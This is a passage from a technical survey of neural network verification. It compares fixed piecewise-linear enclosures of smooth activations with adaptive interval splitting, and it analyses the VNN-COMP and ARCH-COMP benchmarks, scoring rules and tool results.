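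The enclosures were accurate to within 2%. Adding segments did not immediately make the programs harder to solve, and the running time depended much more on the binary variables for the ReLU neurons. But the pendulum has only one sine per time step and 50 ReLU neurons, whereas in a tanh network every neuron would need its own chain.

Sidrane and colleagues tried one tanh controller for the pendulum, with a single layer of 25 neurons. The regions they proved stayed close to those from simulation, but they do not expect the approach to scale as well with tanh as with ReLU. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) describes a later tool, OvertPoly, which also encodes the controller and an enclosure of the physics as MILPs.

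### Fixed pieces and adaptive splits on the example

In the example with its original constant of 0.35, suppose the user cuts each neuron's interval into four equal pieces and encloses the curve on each piece between its chord and the parallel tangent. Solving the resulting MILP exactly gives a minimum of −0.031, at x = −0.5. The real margin there is 0.051, so the counterexample is spurious. Running the solver longer won't help, because it has already found the MILP's true minimum. The user learns only that the specification is false or the pieces are too coarse.

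Cutting each interval into eight pieces, 16 in total, raises the minimum to +0.027 and proves the specification. The adaptive search at midpoints finished with four subproblems because it never had to cut the right half of z1's interval. The difference grows as the margin shrinks. With the constant 0.3004, the adaptive search needed 14 pieces instead of 128.

A compromise is to keep the MILP but add pieces where it fails. In the four-piece program, the solver reaches −0.031 by choosing the piece [−1, 0] for the first neuron, where the lower line is 0.082 below the curve. Splitting that piece at −0.5 raises the minimum to +0.007, which completes the proof with nine pieces instead of 16.

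Marabou's refinement of sigmoid bounds, described earlier, follows the same idea. According to Schwartz and colleagues, an older method by Pulina and Tacchella refines less selectively: it divides every curve into intervals of equal width and narrows them all if the proof fails. Both methods must solve a new problem after each refinement, and the solver repeats much of the search unless it can reuse earlier work. GenBaB keeps the subproblems it has proved and refines only the rest.

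### What fixed pieces offer in return

The main advantage of fixing the pieces is that a MILP solver can then handle the problem. Developers have spent decades improving these solvers' cuts and presolve, which simplifies a problem before the search. In the forum thread, the Gurobi employee writes that algorithms for linear problems are more advanced than those for nonlinear ones. The user can also compute the pieces once and reuse them for many specifications, as long as the pre-activation intervals stay within the range the pieces cover.

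General-purpose cuts may not be enough for a large network, and cuts designed for neural networks often assume very few pieces. Anh-Nguyen (2022), in *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, derives a stronger encoding for each neuron and points out that earlier methods for finding such cuts did not cover activations with more than three pieces, which excludes a tanh neuron with 37. The number of integer variables also matters in practice. Lastruccio and colleagues list having fewer of them as one of three reasons why pruning speeds up optimization over ReLU networks.

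Before version 11.0, Gurobi always replaced function constraints with fixed pieces. Version 11.0 added the option of refining the bounds during the search, which became the default in version 12.0. Gurobi still offers fixed pieces, but only through the deprecated function constraints. Its documentation recommends refinement during the search when accuracy matters, and notes that fixed pieces may otherwise be faster in some cases.

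No one appears to have published a comparison of sound fixed pieces with GenBaB on the same smooth networks. Schwartz and colleagues discuss GenBaB and suggest that their breakpoints could improve its choice of split points, but they did not compare the two methods experimentally. OVERT's comparison with dReal does test fixed pieces against adaptive splitting, but it uses ReLU controllers and a solver that was not designed for neural networks.

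Tao and colleagues come closer in one respect, because they optimized over the same tanh networks in both forms. The networks had 30 to 40 neurons, and the fixed versions used 30 or 58 segments per curve. They conclude that fixed segments can speed up optimization over trained tanh networks but add approximation error, especially in large problems. Their encoding doesn't account for that error, so the speedup is weak evidence of how long a sound proof would take.

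## What the verification competitions show

In most comparisons so far, the developers of one tool chose the networks, ran the experiments and sometimes copied other tools' results from earlier papers. VNN-COMP avoids some of these problems because its organizers run every tool on the same instances. But its benchmarks almost always combine smooth functions with ReLU neurons, so they test interval splitting on smooth activations less well than their size suggests.

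### How VNN-COMP scores a tool

An instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, and whoever proposes it sets the time limits. The ViT benchmark, for example, has 200 instances with a limit of 100 seconds each, or about 5.6 hours in total. Each team picks one of three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two each have a GPU but fewer processors.

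A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organizers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, so a benchmark with 18 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they penalize a false proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool that always guessed "holds" would gain points overall as long as other tools refuted fewer than one in 16 of its guesses.

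### Where the smooth functions are

Kaulen and colleagues describe the 25 benchmarks scored in 2025. Five of them have sigmoids, trigonometric functions or softmax listed among their operations.

**ViT** contains two small vision transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 1/255. The smooth operations are in the attention layers, which multiply computed values and apply softmax. Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. To make verification feasible, the proposers used only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. As in GenBaB's CIFAR-10 tests, they also removed most images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and those that basic bound propagation could verify.

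In **ml4acopf**, a ReLU network takes the demand for electricity on a power grid and predicts how to meet it within the grid's physical limits. The smooth functions come after this network, as sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids in the equations that measure how badly the prediction violates those limits. The proposers built these equations into the network file because VNN-LIB, the competition's specification format, could not express trigonometric functions. Version 2.0, which the competition introduced in 2026, supports nonlinear operations.

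**dist-shift** joins the image generator of Wu and colleagues to a digit classifier. The generator's 784 outputs are sigmoids, and the other activations are ReLU. Of the network's 792 inputs, 784 are the pixels of a fixed image, so only eight can vary.

**nn4sys** contains networks that replace parts of computer systems. Some predict where a record is in a database, some estimate how many records a query will return, and some choose the quality of a video stream. They use ReLU and sigmoid, and the largest has 37 million parameters.

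**yolo** is a reduced version of the object detector YOLOv2, also listed with ReLU and sigmoid. The entry gives the network 1 to 308 inputs, the same as nn4sys, although each image has 3 × 52 × 52 = 8,112 numbers. The input count may be a copying error, and so may the sigmoid.

None of the 25 benchmarks has only smooth hidden activations, and none lists tanh or GELU. The ViT benchmark builds on the transformers of Shi and colleagues, which also contain ReLU neurons. An earlier competition, in 2021, included a fully connected sigmoid network for MNIST. For networks with only tanh or GELU activations, the best evidence still comes from the developers' own experiments.

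Competitors may propose benchmarks, and a team is likely to choose problems that its own tool can handle. The α,β-CROWN team proposed ViT and yolo, and co-proposed nn4sys with researchers at Northeastern University.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

The 2026 competition took place in Lisbon in July with 13 tools, up from seven in 2025. α,β-CROWN won in both years. The table gives the number of instances each tool solved in 2025 and then in 2026, counting both proofs and counterexamples. The 2025 figures use the rule that a counterexample must violate the specification exactly. A dash means that the results list no solved instances for the tool.

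| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 200 | 125, 123 | 67, 63 | 83, 70 | –, – |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 63, 68 | –, 48 | 39, 40 | 17, 19 |
| dist-shift | 72 | 72, 72 | 72, 72 | 71, 72 | 54, 57 |
| nn4sys | 194 | 194, 194 | 120, 121 | 40, 163 | 17, 31 |
| yolo | 72 | 61, 66 | 52, 64 | 40, 50 | 71, – |

dist-shift no longer separates the leading tools. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all of it in 2025, and six tools did so in 2026. The small number of inputs that vary may explain this, since a verifier can split eight inputs directly.

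α,β-CROWN solved 62.5% of the ViT instances in 2025 and 61.5% in 2026. On ml4acopf, its share rose from 91.3% in 2025 to 98.6% in 2026.

Vibecheck, a new tool in 2026, came second overall and had no wrong answers. It came close to α,β-CROWN on all five benchmarks, solving 111 instances of ViT, 66 of ml4acopf, all 72 of dist-shift, 184 of nn4sys and 64 of yolo. Its developers say in the report by Ladner and colleagues that they created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

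Small changes in results from one year to the next mean little, because the instances can change. In dist-shift, for example, seven specifications were false in 2025 and eight in 2026. The hardware can change too. PyRAT ran on the machine without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026, which may account for part of its jump from 40 to 163 on nn4sys.

### Which entries are proofs

A tool can score points in the competition without proving its answers. In 2025, SobolBox came second on ml4acopf with 57 solved instances, 54 of them reported as verified. It evaluates the network at sample inputs, improves the most extreme outputs by local optimization, and treats the range it has found as the full range of outputs. The lowest margin found this way is only an upper bound on the true minimum. SobolBox's developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

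The method's weakness was clear on safeNLP, a benchmark of small ReLU networks that classify sentences. SobolBox reported that 816 of the 1,080 specifications held. When the organizers allowed a small tolerance in checking counterexamples, they counted 403 of those answers as wrong. On ml4acopf in 2026, SobolBox reported no proofs and solved only three instances, all by finding counterexamples.

NNV normally computes a region that contains every possible output, which can give a proof. For larger networks, it also has a method based on conformal prediction. This method runs the network on sample inputs and uses the results to construct a region likely to contain the output for another input. Verification is meant to show that no input in the box violates the specification, but this guarantee is only probabilistic and can hold even if a few inputs do.

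Kaulen and colleagues do not identify the benchmarks on which NNV used this method. NNV may well have used it on yolo in 2025, since it solved 71 instances there, ten more than α,β-CROWN, but was far behind on the other smooth benchmarks. On a CIFAR-100 image benchmark that year, NNV reported that 190 of 200 specifications held and left the other ten open. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's answers must be wrong. The organizers penalized 19 answers when they allowed a tolerance, but none under the exact rule. The newer tool n2v, from the same university, also offers a probabilistic method, so its results need the same caution.

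The most surprising result of 2026 was on ViT, where a tool called ACT reported all 200 instances as verified. α,β-CROWN was next with 123. ACT's developers describe a branch-and-bound verifier, not a sampling method, so these could be real proofs. But there are reasons to doubt them:

- No tool found a counterexample on ViT in either year, so a tool that printed "holds" for every instance would have had the same score.
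- On dist-shift, ACT gave seven wrong answers, all on the eight specifications that were false. In each case, it either claimed a proof or failed to give a valid counterexample.
- On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, ACT solved only 49 of 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 160.

All 200 specifications may be true, since the proposers had already filtered out images that a strong attack could break. ACT's answers could therefore be correct without being proofs. Independently testing ACT on transformers with hidden counterexamples, like those in SoundnessBench, would be much more informative than the score.

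The same limitation applies to nn4sys and yolo, where no tool found a counterexample in either year. Only ml4acopf and dist-shift contained specifications known to be false, and those specifications were few.

### How much splitting adds

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry in 2026, gives a rough idea of what verifiers can do without splitting. It first searches for a counterexample, then runs CROWN and finally α-CROWN, which tunes the bounding lines. If the bound is still not positive, it stops without an answer. It uses auto_LiRPA, the same library as α,β-CROWN. The table compares how many specifications each of the two tools reported as verified.

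| Benchmark, 2026 | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0 | 123 |
| ml4acopf | 17 | 62 |
| dist-shift | 53 | 64 |
| nn4sys | 26 | 194 |
| yolo | 8 | 66 |

These gaps overstate the effect of splitting. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so it may have run out of time on instances that its method could verify. α,β-CROWN also has other techniques, such as cutting planes and a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. The ViT comparison is especially lopsided because the benchmark's proposers removed images that basic bound propagation could verify.

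The table also does not separate splits of smooth functions from splits of ReLU neurons or inputs, but the tests by Shi and colleagues described earlier do. On ml4acopf, the power-grid benchmark, the verifier produced 16 proofs without splitting, 21 when it split only ReLU neurons, and 22 when it also split the smooth operations.

The result was similar for ViT-1-3, a transformer with one layer and three attention heads, where the count rose from 47 to 49. Differences this small could come from the time limit alone.

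These experiments measure what smooth splits add once the verifier already splits ReLU neurons. Smooth splits may still be useful by themselves, because many instances may be provable with either kind of split. The ml4acopf benchmark also had only one instance left to gain. The effect is much larger on networks without ReLU neurons, such as those in GenBaB's CIFAR-10 tests, where splitting smooth neurons more than doubled the number of proofs.

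The descriptions of the other entrants support the view that much of the success in VNN-COMP comes from ReLU splits. α,β-CROWN is the only tool whose description mentions splitting general nonlinear functions. PyRAT splits either the inputs or the ReLU neurons, and still verified 83 ViT instances in 2025. VeriNet and Marabou, which can split sigmoids, did not enter in 2025 or 2026. α,β-CROWN's lead on ViT and ml4acopf may therefore come more from its bounds, GPU use and ReLU splits than from interval splitting on smooth functions.

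### Sigmoid and tanh controllers in ARCH-COMP

Networks with no ReLU neurons do appear in another competition, ARCH-COMP, which has a category for feedback systems with neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. The organizers run all the tools on the same hardware but do not rank them.

One benchmark, which OVERT also verified, is TORA, the cart with a rotating weight. Two of its three controllers have three hidden layers of 20 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output, so all their activations are smooth. The controller reads the cart's position and speed and the weight's angle and rotation speed, and sets the weight's angular acceleration every half second. From a small box of starting states, the system must reach a target region within five seconds.

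The network is tiny compared with those in VNN-COMP, but the verifier has to analyze up to ten of its decisions in sequence. The system multiplies the network's output by 11, so an error of 0.01 in a bound on the output becomes an error of 0.11 in the acceleration. That error widens the set of possible states, which widens the pre-activation intervals at the next decision.

The starting box is only 0.02 to 0.03 wide in each direction, so the relaxation of each neuron can be very tight at first. If a sigmoid's pre-activation interval is 0.1 wide and the curve bends only one way over it, the curve is at most about 0.00012 from its chord, so splitting that neuron would gain almost nothing. Tracking how the state variables depend on one another can matter more, because a verifier that treats them as independent includes many impossible states.

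The four tools handle the controller and the physics in different ways:

- **CROWN-Reach** bounds the controller with CROWN or α-CROWN. It combines these linear bounds with Taylor models of the physics, which consist of a polynomial and an interval for the remaining error. If the result is too loose, it splits the set of input states.
- **CORA** uses polynomial zonotopes, which are sets described by polynomials and can therefore have curved boundaries. It can also refine its approximations of individual neurons automatically.
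- **JuliaReach** uses ordinary zonotopes for the network, which have flat sides, and Taylor models for the physics.
- **immrax** combines CROWN's linear bounds with interval methods. It assumes that the controller acts continuously, so for TORA it analyses a slightly different system from one that updates every half second.

None of these descriptions mentions splitting a neuron's pre-activation interval. CROWN-Reach can use much of the same bounding code as α,β-CROWN, but it splits states instead. TORA has only four state variables, so splitting the box of states is practical, and the smaller pieces give tighter bounds on both the controller and the physics. Splitting a sigmoid's interval would tighten the bounds on the physics only indirectly, through the controller's output.
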